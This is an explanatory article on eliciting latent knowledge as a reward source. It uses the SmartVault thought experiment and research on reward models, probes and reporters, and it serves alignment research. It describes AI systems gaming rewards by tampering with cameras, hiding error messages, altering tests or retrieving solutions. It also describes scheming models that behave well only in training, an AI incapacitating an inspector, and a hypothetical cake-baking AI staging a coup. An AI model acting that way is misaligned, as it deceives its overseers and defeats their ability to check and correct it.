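# Latent-knowledge reporters as a source of reward independent of human judgment

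## The problem: rewards based on what people can see

Developers train many AI systems by rewarding results that people approve of. People can judge only what they see or hear about, so this training may produce a system that makes bad results look good. One proposed remedy uses latent knowledge, meaning facts that a model represents and uses internally but that its outputs and the available observations do not reveal. If developers could read those facts out of the model, they could base the reward on them as well as on appearances. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the problem of extracting these facts and gave its standard example. The paper came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend.

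### The SmartVault

The example is the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond. It has a camera, many other sensors, and actuators that can work together in complicated ways to stop a robbery. The owner can watch the room through the camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators well enough to protect the diamond, so an AI operates them.

That AI has a predictor, which takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show if the AI takes those actions. Its planner searches many such sequences and chooses the one whose forecast scores best. The scores come from a model trained to imitate people who watch forecast videos and rate how good the outcome looks. This lets the planner compare far more plans than people could watch forecasts for. People can follow some of these plans step by step, but many are too complicated, so people can judge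 them only by the forecast video.

Some plans that end with a diamond on the screen involve putting a fake on the pedestal or interfering with the camera. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a retelling by Scott Alexander for general readers, a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond to the front of the lens, and the judges see a diamond and approve. Alexander stresses that training would push the AI towards letting the thief work even if it could easily stop him, because the judges would approve of a robbery hidden by the photograph but not of a failed defence they could see. Researchers use the terms sensor tampering and measurement tampering for making measurements show a good outcome that did not occur.

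### How a judgment becomes a reward

A reward is a number that measures how well an attempt went. In reinforcement learning, a system makes many attempts. After each batch, the training algorithm slightly changes the system's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that actions that earned high rewards become more likely. Researchers call a planner trained this way a policy.

For many tasks, nobody can write a formula for success. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) described a way to learn one from people. A simulated robot began by moving at random. Periodically, a person saw two video clips and picked the one that came closer to a backflip. The algorithm fitted a model of the goal to these choices, trained the robot against that model, and then showed the person new clips. The robot learned to backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour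 of the person's time, while it practised for about 70 hours in simulation. So the person never saw most of the behaviour that the training rewarded. The fitted model, called a reward model, scored it instead.

Language-model developers adopted the same scheme under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers, and a reward model learns to give the better one the higher score. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the practical reasons: a reward model saves human labour, and comparisons get round the inconsistency of the scores that people assign directly. The usual mathematical model of a comparison supposes that each outcome has some worth *G* to the person, who prefers outcome *a* to outcome *b* with probability

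P(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(*G*(*a*) − *G*(*b*)))).

The constant β measures how closely choices follow worth. If two outcomes have equal worth, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. With β = 1, an outcome worth 2 more than the other has about an 88% chance. Fitting a reward model uses the formula in reverse to find the differences in worth that best explain many observed choices.

The formula assumes that the person knows what *a* and *b* were. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. Its judge sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and compares outcomes by their expected value under that belief. A standard reward model then learns how good things look to the judge, and training maximises that. In the paper's example, an AI assistant installing software for a user can redirect error messages so that they never reach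 the screen. A screen without errors might mean that the assistant left the system untouched, or that the installation failed and the errors were hidden. If the user assumes that a clean screen means nothing failed, the assistant learns to hide errors.

Similarly, in OpenAI's 2017 work, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evidence from language models is more systematic. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's output was correct, then compared their verdicts with the known answers. After RLHF, the models were more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong outputs rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming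 problems. These increases might be smaller if people had a day to judge each answer, but commercial training does not usually give them that long.

A milder case occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly more inclined to flatter. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its early assessment was that this may have contributed, in combination with other changes. In both this case and the camera example, the reward rises with the approval of someone who may be mistaken.

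### More cameras, closer attention

The obvious response is to let the judges see more, and it often works. For the robot hand, OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a much larger example, in which AI agents are trained to repair software and rewarded when the repaired program passes a set of tests. An agent can pass without doing the repair, for instance by finding the original programmers' solution or altering the tests. The team filtered out tasks with unreliable tests and monitored the steps each agent took. Across three versions of a standard software-repair benchmark, the share of tasks that agents passed in these ways fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share they solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

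Those numbers are evidence that better checking can help. The team nonetheless concludes that no fixed reward function stays effective as the policy becomes more capable, and some of its data support this. It had already removed later changes from the project histories and cut off network access for tasks that did not need it. With these restrictions in place, runs in which an agent tampered with the testing machinery succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 60% for runs overall. Runs in which an agent retrieved a ready-made solution succeeded 72% of the time. The correlation is weak and does not establish cause, but it fits the team's account that stronger agents find shortcuts the environment's designers did not anticipate.

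Christiano and colleagues also favour using many independent sensors, but would not rely on them. Cameras that watch one another are harder to defeat all at once, but the owner can only find out whether they are hard enough to defeat by trying them, and the answer may change when the planner improves. The arrangement also seems unstable, because the owner has to keep installing sensors to protect the diamond from the owner's own security system. Sending a person to look does not solve the problem, because an inspector who writes a report is, for this purpose, one more sensor. In the worst case they consider, the AI incapacitates the inspector and writes the report itself.

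Paying closer attention does not help when people cannot interpret the data. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) gives the example of a drone that streams its laser scans to a human operator. Both receive the same scans, but only the drone can interpret them, so it may have much better estimates of what is in front of it.

How much these arguments matter depends on how capable one expects the systems to be. The Qwen Team's monitors caught tricks that a competent programmer would recognise. ARC worries about plans whose steps the monitor can't understand, and catching the first kind of trick is little evidence that a monitor could catch the second. Alexander mentions ordinary remedies, such as a 3D model of the room or a good security engineer for the camera, and explains that ARC deliberately sets them aside because it wants a method that would still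 work if people could never be sure of their instruments.

### What a correct forecast implies

Suppose a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens and then takes the diamond. A predictor that ignored the photograph would forecast an empty pedestal, but the footage will show a diamond. To forecast the footage reliably, a predictor must therefore compute something that differs depending on whether a photograph covers the lens. Christiano and colleagues base their proposal on the intuition that a model that correctly forecasts what a disabled camera will show must, in some sense, "know" that the camera is disabled.

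They keep the quotation marks and offer no formal definition of knowledge. Instead, they informally test, among other things, whether the fact affects the forecast, whether some feature of the model's computation reliably varies with the fact, and whether that feature explains why the forecasts are accurate. They consider a case that passes all the tests a strong candidate for knowledge, however philosophers settle the borderline cases. The argument supports the claim that the information is somewhere in the predictor, but doesn't establish where or in what form.

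*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a forum post on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), explains why a predictor can know things its developers do not by looking at where its training data come from. A model that learns only from questions people have answered has no source from which to acquire abilities far beyond theirs. A predictor learns from sensor recordings, where the next stretch of footage shows whether its forecast was right, even if nobody understands the plan whose outcome it was forecasting.

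The facts that the judges lack may also be ordinary. People easily understand the question "Is the camera showing the room in front of it?", which is about the world rather than the AI's motives. A judge who received a truthful "no" could reject the plan without learning how the tampering worked. According to an answer in *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, human feedback would be enough if overseers knew everything the model knows, and the point of eliciting the model's knowledge is to supply what they are missing. People would still decide which outcomes are good, but they would no longer depend on the camera to learn which outcome had occurred.

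### When behaviour gives nothing away

A second argument for looking inside a model concerns scheming models, which behave well during training in order to pursue other goals later. Suppose two models guard the diamond equally well throughout training, but only one would continue afterward, while the other does it only because good behavior will lead its developers to put it in charge of a real vault. If both take the same actions in every training situation, any reward computed from their actions will be the same, so the reward gives no basis for selecting one over the other. More cameras would not help, because the diamond really is safe in both cases.

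Sensor tampering differs from scheming in that the planner earns a high score for a bad outcome, and a true answer about the diamond would correct the score. A scheming model's high score is already accurate, because the outcome is good. To catch it, researchers would have to look at something other than the state of the vault, such as what the model is aiming at. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a policy trained on their improved reward might still behave catastrophically once deployed. They still expect the techniques to carry over to scheming, because both problems require a way to favour an honest model over another that does equally well in training.

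### Reading the inside of a model

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. An image or a text enters as a list of numbers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives using its parameters, which stay fixed after training, and passes the results to the next layer until the last one produces the output. The numbers computed inside the network are called activations, and they change with every input. Any trace of the photograph over the lens in a particular forecast must therefore be in the activations. There may be many thousands of them, with no labels to show which ones indicate that the camera is covered.

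The simplest tool for finding such a trace is a probe, a small classifier trained to read one fact from a model's activations. To build one for the vault, researchers would collect activations from many forecasts where they already knew whether something was covering the camera. They would then multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results, looking for weights that make the total high when the camera was covered and low when it wasn't. The total for a new forecast is the probe's answer. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites similar earlier work as a sign that models often hold relevant knowledge before their outputs reliably express it.

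A reporter is a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions about the world. A probe can do this for a single yes-or-no question, but Christiano and colleagues have in mind a more general reporter that takes questions in ordinary language. They picture the predictor as first inferring what is happening and then generating a video from the result, though they grant that a real network may not divide so neatly. The reporter is a second output, or "head", attached to the first stage, so it has access to whatever the predictor has inferred. If asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, a truthful reporter could answer "no" even when the predicted video shows it there.

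## From a model's answer to a reward: predictor, reporter and planner

A truthful "no" from the reporter protects the diamond only if it affects which plan the SmartVault carries out. In the setup Christiano and colleagues describe, the planner proposes a plan, the predictor forecasts its outcome, and the reporter answers a set list of questions about it, such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" and "Does the video show what is actually happening?" A scoring rule turns the answers into a number, which the planner compares with the numbers for other plans. All this happens before the vault acts, so considering a bad plan uses only computing time.

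### Two scores for the same plan

Let *a* be a plan and *z* the predictor's internal state once it has worked out what *a* would lead to. The predictor generates a video *v*(*z*) from that state, and people would give the video a rating *h*. The camera-only score is the average rating over the outcomes that the predictor considers possible:

*C*(*a*) = E[*h*(*v*(*z*))].

With a reporter *r*, questions *q*₁ to *q*ₖ and a scoring rule *u*, the score becomes

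*R*(*a*) = E[*u*(*r*(*q*₁, *z*), …, *r*(*q*ₖ, *z*))].

Both scores start from *z*, but the camera-only score depends on *z* only through the video, so two states that produce the same video get the same score. The reporter reads *z* directly and can give different answers for them. The rule *u* may be as simple as 1 for "the diamond is there" and 0 otherwise. Christiano and colleagues imagine people watching the video alongside the reporter's answers and revising their ratings.

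People can label the reporter's answers only after seeing the footage that a plan produced, so in Christiano and colleagues' more detailed version, the reporter is trained on the predictor's states after the predictor has processed that footage too. When the planner compares plans, the footage doesn't exist yet, and the reporter has to use the forecast alone.

The idea of rewarding what a model infers predates the SmartVault. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes an agent that can alter its own observations and is scored on a feature of the environment it never observes directly. The agent has to learn a model of its environment first, so the designer writes a specification of the feature and looks for the matching variable in the learned model.

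*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analysed this approach with a small grid world. An agent earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area, and it can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. If the reward depends on what the camera shows, the best strategy is to fill the view with pictures and walk to the goal. Basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are removes the incentive to use the pictures, but only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent can gain by acquiring beliefs that the reward function misreads. To find the right variable, the SmartVault relies on a trained reporter instead of the written specification Hibbard used.

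### Three plans for the vault

Suppose the planner is choosing between guarding the diamond, faking the camera feed and doing nothing. The numbers below are invented. Assume the predictor's probabilities are accurate, people believe what the camera shows, and the score is the reported probability that the diamond is still there.

| Plan | Diamond kept | Diamond on camera | Camera-only score | Score with direct translator | Score with human simulator |
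|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | **0.90** | 0.90 |
| Fake the feed | 0.10 | 0.99 | **0.99** | 0.10 | **0.99** |
| Do nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the camera-only score *C*, the planner selects the fake. A direct translator, which converts what the predictor represents into human terms, gives the fake 0.10, so the planner guards the diamond instead. A human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the video. Its answers therefore depend on *z* only through *v*(*z*), so *R* reduces to *C* and the planner still selects the fake.

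A reporter might also fall between these extremes. Of 100 forecasts in which the vault fakes the feed, 99 show a diamond but only 10 contain one, so about 89 show a diamond that is gone. If the reporter wrongly reports a diamond in a fraction *m* of those 89 and is otherwise right, faking scores 0.10 + 0.89*m*. Even at *m* = 0.8, faking would score only 0.81, which is still lower than the score for guarding.

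But that tolerance depends on the errors being spread evenly. Suppose instead that there are ten ways to fake the feed, and the reporter always catches nine of them but never the tenth. It now misses far fewer fakes overall, but the tenth method scores 0.99, and a planner that considers all ten will choose it. The reporter's average accuracy therefore matters less than whether the planner can find a plan on which the reporter fails.

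### Ways to use the score

How hard the planner looks for such a plan depends on how it uses the score. The SmartVault's planner searches through many plans, but a practical system would use additional learned models to decide which plans to consider. Those models might contain knowledge that people lack, so Christiano and colleagues would want to elicit knowledge from each of them as well.

Search has one safety advantage, which Everitt and colleagues analyse as current-RF (reward function) optimisation. The planner evaluates every possible future with the scoring program it has now. Suppose one plan is to let the thief in and rewrite the program so that it always returns the top score. The forecast for that plan contains no diamond, so the current program gives it a low score. A standard reinforcement-learning agent may gain by rewriting the program, because its reward comes from whatever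 program is running afterwards.

A lighter method is to generate several candidates and keep the one that scores best. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) from the interpretability company Goodfire did this with a language model's factual errors. They trained probes on the activations of Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight model from Google. Some probes flagged claims that were probably false. The model then wrote up to 256 attempts at retracting or correcting each flagged claim. A majority vote among the attempts determined whether to retract or correct the claim, and another probe chose the best attempt of the winning type.

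For comparison, the team had Gemma grade its own attempts from 1 to 10. With 256 attempts, choosing by probe resolved nearly 15 percentage points more of the errors than choosing by Gemma's grades. Gemma's activations evidently held information about the quality of its attempts that was missing from its grades. These results may overstate the probes' performance because the same kind of AI grader labelled their training data and judged the results, although the team audited its verdicts by hand.

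A planner that picks the best of a few sampled plans is less likely to exploit a reporter's errors than one that searches widely. Suppose one plan in a thousand is a fake that the reporter misses, and every such fake gets the top score. A planner that draws 32 plans at random will choose one of these fakes about 3% of the time. With 256 plans, the chance rises to about 23%, and with 10,000 the planner is practically certain to choose one.

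Reinforcement learning uses the score to change the policy itself. Christiano and colleagues mention this option only in a footnote, but Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma this way, using the probe's score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance as the reward. With the probes still running alongside it, the trained model produced 58% fewer false claims than the original. Cost was a large part of the appeal. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with the team's estimate of about $344,000 for the AI grader. A policy trained this way also keeps its new behavior when no reporter is running, including anything it learned from the reporter's mistakes.

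Finally, developers can train a reward model to predict the reporter-based score and use its predictions as the reward. This makes sense when producing the original score is slow, for instance because people deliberate over the answers. The reward model needs more input than the video *v*(*z*), because with the video alone it cannot distinguish two states that look alike on camera, and the information the reporter supplied is lost.

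### Reading a frozen copy or the model in training

In the SmartVault, the reporter reads the predictor and the reward affects only the planner, so rewarding a plan does not alter the predictor. But a language model uses the same parameters to store what it knows and to determine what it does, so training on the reward changes both.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, explains why the division matters. He accepts the common objection that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts also trains it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. But he argues that the objection is much weaker if the reward trains only the system's desires, while the system learns its beliefs separately, through prediction. Then "the loop doesn't close", he writes, because the reward does not directly alter the beliefs that the detector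 reads. He adds in a footnote that the reward can still encourage deception indirectly, because if the system happens to try a deception that the detector misses, the reward will make it more likely to repeat that deception.

Prasad and colleagues approximated this separation by keeping a frozen copy of the original model. During training, the policy writes a correction, the frozen copy reads it, and the probe scores the frozen copy's activations. The policy therefore cannot raise its reward by changing how it represents a falsehood internally. In its review of the experiments, *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) distinguishes this from writing falsehoods that the frozen copy represents as true, which the policy could still learn to do. The policy may also come to know things that the frozen copy does not, because only the policy keeps learning.

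Reading the live model avoids that gap, but the way the model represents its beliefs may change as it trains. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which one version of a predictor represents 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), while another version represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function built for the first version would encourage the opposite behaviour when applied to the second, even though the world had not changed and nobody had tried to fool the reward function.

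*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) describes two further choices for developers who read the live model. The first is whether to let the training algorithm calculate how each activation should change to improve the probe's score, or to give the policy only the score, as a reward. The calculation provides detailed directions for fooling the probe, while the score alone provides much less information. The second is whether to retrain the probe regularly to keep up with the model. The post's author suspects that retraining would make the method work better but worries that it would gradually produce a model that no probe can read. If the probe stayed fixed, researchers could probably still train a new one to read the model afterwards. The author presents these as intuitions that need testing.

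### From one vault to any task

Christiano and colleagues hope that reporters could eventually help supply a reward for almost any task, and they illustrate this with a deliberately silly example. Suppose the most efficient way to train an extremely intelligent AI is to have it bake cakes and to score each one from 1 to 10. The resulting system, Cakey, eventually becomes capable enough to stage a coup and force everyone to rate its cakes 10 forever.

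The aim is to obtain the skills and knowledge that Cakey would have developed, but without training a system to maximise cake scores. Developers would search for instructions that let a person with AI assistants bake cakes as delicious as Cakey's. The best instructions might be useful but opaque, such as "run this physics simulation", where nobody can tell which parts of the simulation correspond to people. The reporter would translate the simulation into familiar concepts, such as whether people are alive.

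The assisted person could then use the simulation and the translation to score predicted futures. The suggested procedure gives higher scores to futures in which people are safe and have kept their options open, and it leaves people in the future to decide harder questions about what to aim for. Developers would distil the scores into a reward model and use it to train a replacement called Hopefully-Aligned-Cakey.

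This is a sketch, and the authors expect many problems at every step. The search for instructions relies on methods they call speculative, so a perfect reporter would not complete the plan. They still think that the translation contains much of the difficulty, and that translating mundane facts could be enough. They call this narrow elicitation, which means getting true answers only to questions that people already understand and that have unambiguous answers, such as "Is anyone in this building alive?" They place questions like "How good are the consequences of this plan?" well outside what they ask of a reporter.

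### What people still decide

If the reporter is truthful, the reward does not depend on anyone judging whether the diamond survived a given plan, even when the plan is too complicated for anyone to follow. It still depends on human judgment through the scoring rule, the questions and the labels.

True answers can't determine the scoring rule, because it expresses what people want. Suppose that guarding the diamond also carries a 0.30 probability of injuring someone, while doing nothing carries none. A truthful reporter can supply the probabilities, but someone has to choose *w*, how much an injury counts relative to the diamond. Guarding scores 0.90 − 0.30*w* and doing nothing scores 0.50, so guarding scores higher only if *w* is below about 1.33.

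Somebody also had to think to ask about injuries. A broad question, such as whether the video shows what is really happening, covers many kinds of tampering but would not reveal an injury outside the frame. Christiano and colleagues accept that important events may occur that people lack the concepts to ask about. They aim only to distinguish the ordinary explanation of what the camera shows from the alternatives. If the footage shows happy people, for example, they want to know whether the camera is filming those people or a moving picture of them.

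The labels are the least visible of the three. In Christiano and colleagues' basic scheme, a weak AI operates the vault, so people can follow everything it does and any tampering is obvious. People ask questions that they think have clear answers, and training penalises the reporter for answers they consider wrong. In Friedl and colleagues' formal definition of a training strategy, the training objective can depend only on variables that the developers observe. Prasad and colleagues replaced most of the human labelling with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model that checked claims by searching the web, but the labels still depend on an outside observer's judgment. Whether the labels come from people or a model, the reporter learns from cases that someone could check, and developers then rely on its answers in cases that nobody can.

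## Why a reporter trained on human labels may simulate the human

The simplest way to train a reporter is to use only cases that people can judge. Developers then have to hope that the reporter generalises well, meaning that it still answers truthfully about plans that nobody can judge, even though its training included none.

Christiano and colleagues worried that a reporter trained on human labels might learn a sensible-looking rule, which is to give the answer that a person watching the video would give. At first sight, they also found it plausible that the reporter would answer from what the predictor knows. The predictor already has some understanding of what is happening in the vault, and translating that understanding into human language may be the most natural way to answer a question. They set aside bizarre failures, such as a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when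 it says "banana", because standard techniques for discouraging needlessly complicated solutions would probably rule those out.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* looks for failures through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a situation where it would fail. The situation need only be possible, not likely, but the breaker must argue that the reporter gives a clearly wrong answer to a question the model understands and has the information to answer correctly. Borderline cases, such as a thief replacing a diamond's atoms one by one over many years, don't count.

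### Two ways to answer a question

The breaker supposes that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets in order to break the simple strategy. A Bayes net is a probability model drawn as a network. Its nodes are variables, such as whether the diamond is in the room or the voltage on a wire. Arrows show which nodes depend directly on which others, and each node has a rule that gives its probabilities given the values of the nodes it depends on. Together, the rules assign a probability to every possible combination of values. Inference means fixing the values of the observed nodes and calculating the probabilities of the rest.

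The predictor takes the first part of the video and the planned actions as given, then infers everything else, including how the video continues. Any tampering that affects the forecast is reflected somewhere in the inferred probabilities. The human has a different net, with nodes for familiar things. To label a case, the human uses the actions and the whole video to infer what probably happened, then answers from the relevant nodes.

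A direct translator calculates the values of the human's nodes from the predictor's. Suppose the human has a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a node for every point in space, recording what is there. The translator finds the points where the predictor places the diamond and checks which of the human's locations contains them. This lets it report whether the diamond is in the vault, whatever the camera shows.

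A human simulator copies over only the video and the actions, then makes the inference the human would make from them. It does not use the predictor's nodes for the diamond. Christiano and colleagues say that the translator fills in what the human *should* believe and the simulator fills in what the human *would* believe.

Earlier in 2021, Christiano had put the same contrast in symbols in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. Let *s*′ be a complete course of events as the AI's model describes it, and *s* a course of events in human terms. Let *O*′(*s*′) and *O*(*s*) be the videos that these would produce. Direct translation applies a map *c* that takes each *s*′ to the matching *s*. The simulator replaces *c* with

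*c*\*(*s*′) = P(*s* | *O*(*s*) = *O*′(*s*′)),

where P is the human's probability model. In Christiano's example, either there is a cat in the room or someone has hacked the camera to show one. The map *c* keeps these situations apart, while *c*\* turns both into "there is a cat", because that is what a human would conclude from the video.

### A theft in numbers

Suppose a person thinks the odds of a theft that leaves the video looking normal are 1 to 1,000. Bayes' rule says that the odds after watching the video are the odds beforehand multiplied by how much likelier the video is if there was a theft:

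P(stolen | video) / P(safe | video) = (1 / 1,000) × P(video | stolen) / P(video | safe).

The video looks equally normal whether the diamond is safe or stolen, so the last ratio is 1 and the odds of theft stay at 1 to 1,000. The person concludes that the diamond is safe with probability 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%, and the human simulator reports the same. But the predictor may have computed that this plan lets a thief in and loops old footage, so its variable for the diamond indicates "stolen".

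An obvious theft is different. Say the person puts the odds of one at 1 to 100, and an empty pedestal is 100,000 times likelier after such a theft than with the diamond still in place. Seeing an empty pedestal raises the odds of theft to 1,000 to 1. If the predictor is 99.9% sure of the truth in every case, the two reporters give these probabilities that the diamond is safe:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
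|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Obvious theft | Empty pedestal | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Hidden theft | Diamond | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The training data contain only cases like the first two rows, where the reporters give the same answer. The person's estimate of 1 in 1,000 may be accurate for ordinary days. It stops being accurate when a planner searches for plans that score well, because the simulator scores a hidden theft as highly as an uneventful day.

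A real predictor is unlikely to be a single tidy Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues accept this, but argue that a strategy meant to work in every case should at least work in this simple one, and they expect realistic models to sometimes do something similar. They also think a messier predictor would probably make an honest reporter harder to train, though the difficulty might only appear in larger models.

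"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" includes a version of the problem set in the Game of Life, to check that the argument doesn't depend on vague talk of diamonds. The game is a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor tracks individual cells. The imaginary humans see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and think in terms of objects. One type of object, called D, is a five-cell pattern that travels diagonally. Asked how likely it is that a D will be at a certain place and time, the translator adds up the probabilities of all the cell histories in which the pattern appears there. The simulator converts each history into block counts, works out which objects a human would infer from the counts, and averages the results.

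This version also suggests why training might favor the simulator. The translator needs a dictionary that lists the cell pattern for every object, and the dictionary's length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The simulator needs only the rules by which humans expect objects to behave, and Christiano and colleagues assume that these rules grow more slowly. If familiar objects consist of enough cells, the honest translator is more complicated than the simulator.

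### What the labels can and cannot decide

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the reporter's answers are from the labels. If every label is correct, the translator and the simulator have the same loss. More labels of the same kind would not help, because the truth and human belief would still agree in every case. The outcome then depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to arrive at one solution rather than another when both fit the data. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which of the two reporters training would find. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compares the choice to flipping a coin.

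A direct translator and a human simulator fit correct labels equally well, but mistaken labels favor the simulator. Suppose that in 50 of 10,000 labeled cases, a glass replica was on the pedestal and people marked the diamond as present. The predictor's internal state distinguishes glass from diamond, so the direct translator gives the true answer every time and disagrees with those 50 labels. A good simulator of these people matches all 10,000.

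A common loss for yes-or-no questions is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that the reporter gave to the labelled answer. Suppose both reporters always answer with 99% confidence. Each match adds about 0.0145 to the loss, and each mismatch adds about 6.64. The total is about 476 for the translator and about 145 for the simulator, so training to reduce this loss tends to favor the reporter that repeats the mistakes.

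The mistakes have to be systematic for this to happen. If the 50 errors were random slips that couldn't be predicted from the reporter's input, the simulator would fail to reproduce them too, and the losses would be equal again. A large network might also memorise the 50 exceptions and translate honestly everywhere else. But correct labels can also favour imitation. A comment on Christiano's *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021) points out that a true answer can usually be worded in many ways. A reporter that has to reproduce the human's exact words therefore benefits from modelling how that person thinks.

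A strong enough inductive bias towards honesty could outweigh some errors in the labels. A rough model is a learner that minimises the loss plus the number of bits needed to describe the reporter. In the replica example, the simulator's advantage in loss is about 331 bits, so this learner would still choose the direct translator if its description were more than 331 bits shorter than the simulator's. Real networks don't follow such an exact rule, but the example shows why Christiano and colleagues expect to be able to tolerate some errors if they can first find a method that favours honesty when the labels are perfect.

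They estimate that margin cautiously. If 10,000 labels are enough to train an honest reporter, developers can tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000, since the training set would then probably contain no errors. The rate in the replica example is much higher, at 1 in 200. They still consider label errors the more tractable problem, with several promising remedies, and think inductive bias is more likely to be a fundamental obstacle.

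### The strawberry and the button

Christiano and colleagues credit earlier writers with much of this argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI alignment researchers, described essentially the same failure in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, a wiki article he last edited in 2016. He imagines teaching an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One person, User1, places objects in front of the AI's webcam, and another, User2, presses a button to register a success whenever the object looks like a strawberry. After training, the AI might get the button pressed by making a plastic strawberry that fools User2, or by building a small robot that presses it.

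Each label results from a chain of causes. A farm grows a strawberry, User1 puts it on the pedestal, User2 sees it and decides what it is, and User2's finger presses the button. The developers want the AI to learn about the strawberry, but a concept from later in the chain can fit the labels better because it also reflects any errors along the way. In Yudkowsky's example, User2 slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. Facts about strawberries can't explain that label, but a model of what causes the button press can, and it would even learn to detect banana peels on the control-room floor.

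The problem may also appear late. An AI that understands strawberries but not people can only learn the intended concept. Once it understands User2's psychology, it can also learn the concept "whatever User2 takes for a strawberry", which fits the labels better. By that reasoning, getting an honest reporter from a weak predictor is limited evidence that the same training would produce an honest one from a stronger predictor.

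Christiano's 2021 posts moved the discussion from strawberries to question answering. In *A naive alignment strategy*, an AI earns money for its owner and also answers questions such as "why did Alice just wire $1000 into my bank account?" The owner trains it on questions that people can answer reliably. If the AI bought a stock because it expects a merger, the owner wants to hear about the merger. Christiano called answering honestly the "intended policy". The alternative is an "instrumental policy" of doing whatever gives a low loss, and the main example is predicting how a human would answer.

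He gave two reasons why training might produce the instrumental policy. The first was the predictable label errors that had concerned Yudkowsky. The second was that an AI whose task involves predicting people already has most of the machinery for predicting their answers, but may have to build new machinery to put its own knowledge into words. He had proposed an algorithm to deal with both problems, but did not think it succeeded. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which came out of joint work with Christiano, identified many more problems with the proposal and ways to patch some of them.

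Christiano's post on world-model mismatches added a difficulty the algorithm did not appear to handle. Even if an AI has no other use for a model of people, the map *c* between its concepts and theirs might be so complicated that simulating a person is simpler. Christiano called his argument for this shaky, but the ARC report made this difficulty the centre of the problem. An AI that starts without a model of people could still learn one while training as a reporter, so hiding the predictor's knowledge of humans from the reporter would not be enough.

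### Reasons to expect honesty

Many machine-learning researchers doubt that a reporter trained on human labels would learn to simulate the human. Christiano had the impression, after seven years of conversations with them, that a large share of the optimists expect to find a way to get capable models to generalise honestly. Many alignment researchers, by contrast, were very sceptical of the whole project. Christiano himself thought researchers should find the simplest hard case before concluding that the problem is hard.

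Alex Turner, an alignment researcher with a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory, made one of the more detailed arguments for optimism in the comments on *Article review discovering latent knowledge Burns Ye et al*, a blog post about a method for finding what language models know. The post argued that training an AI to report its beliefs would require a reward based on whether its reports were accurate, which nobody can check. Turner replied that such a reward is neither necessary nor sufficient. Developers might reward truthful answers only occasionally, and sometimes by mistake, and still end up with a model whose training has connected its knowledge of the world to its outputs.

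This reply depends on Turner's view, set out in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), that reward strengthens the computations that led to it and does not make reward itself the goal. Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training reinforces the computations active at that moment, which concern rubbish and bins, so the robot has no particular reason to go after the button. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures whose main aim is genetic fitness. *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities* gives the example of a trainer who rewards a dog for lifting its front paws slightly. The trainer doesn't value raised paws, but rewarding them helps the dog learn to stand up. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard*, Turner concludes that a loss function need not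 accurately express what its designers want.

Yudkowsky's button and Turner's button lead to opposite predictions because Yudkowsky and Turner ask different questions. Yudkowsky asks which concept best fits the labels, and considers an AI intelligent enough to find it. Turner asks which of the network's existing computations a real training process would strengthen. Turner's question is closer to how developers train networks today. But the answer depends on what the network already computes, and if a predictor models both diamonds and people, training could produce either a reporter that says what happened to the diamond or one that says what a human would believe.

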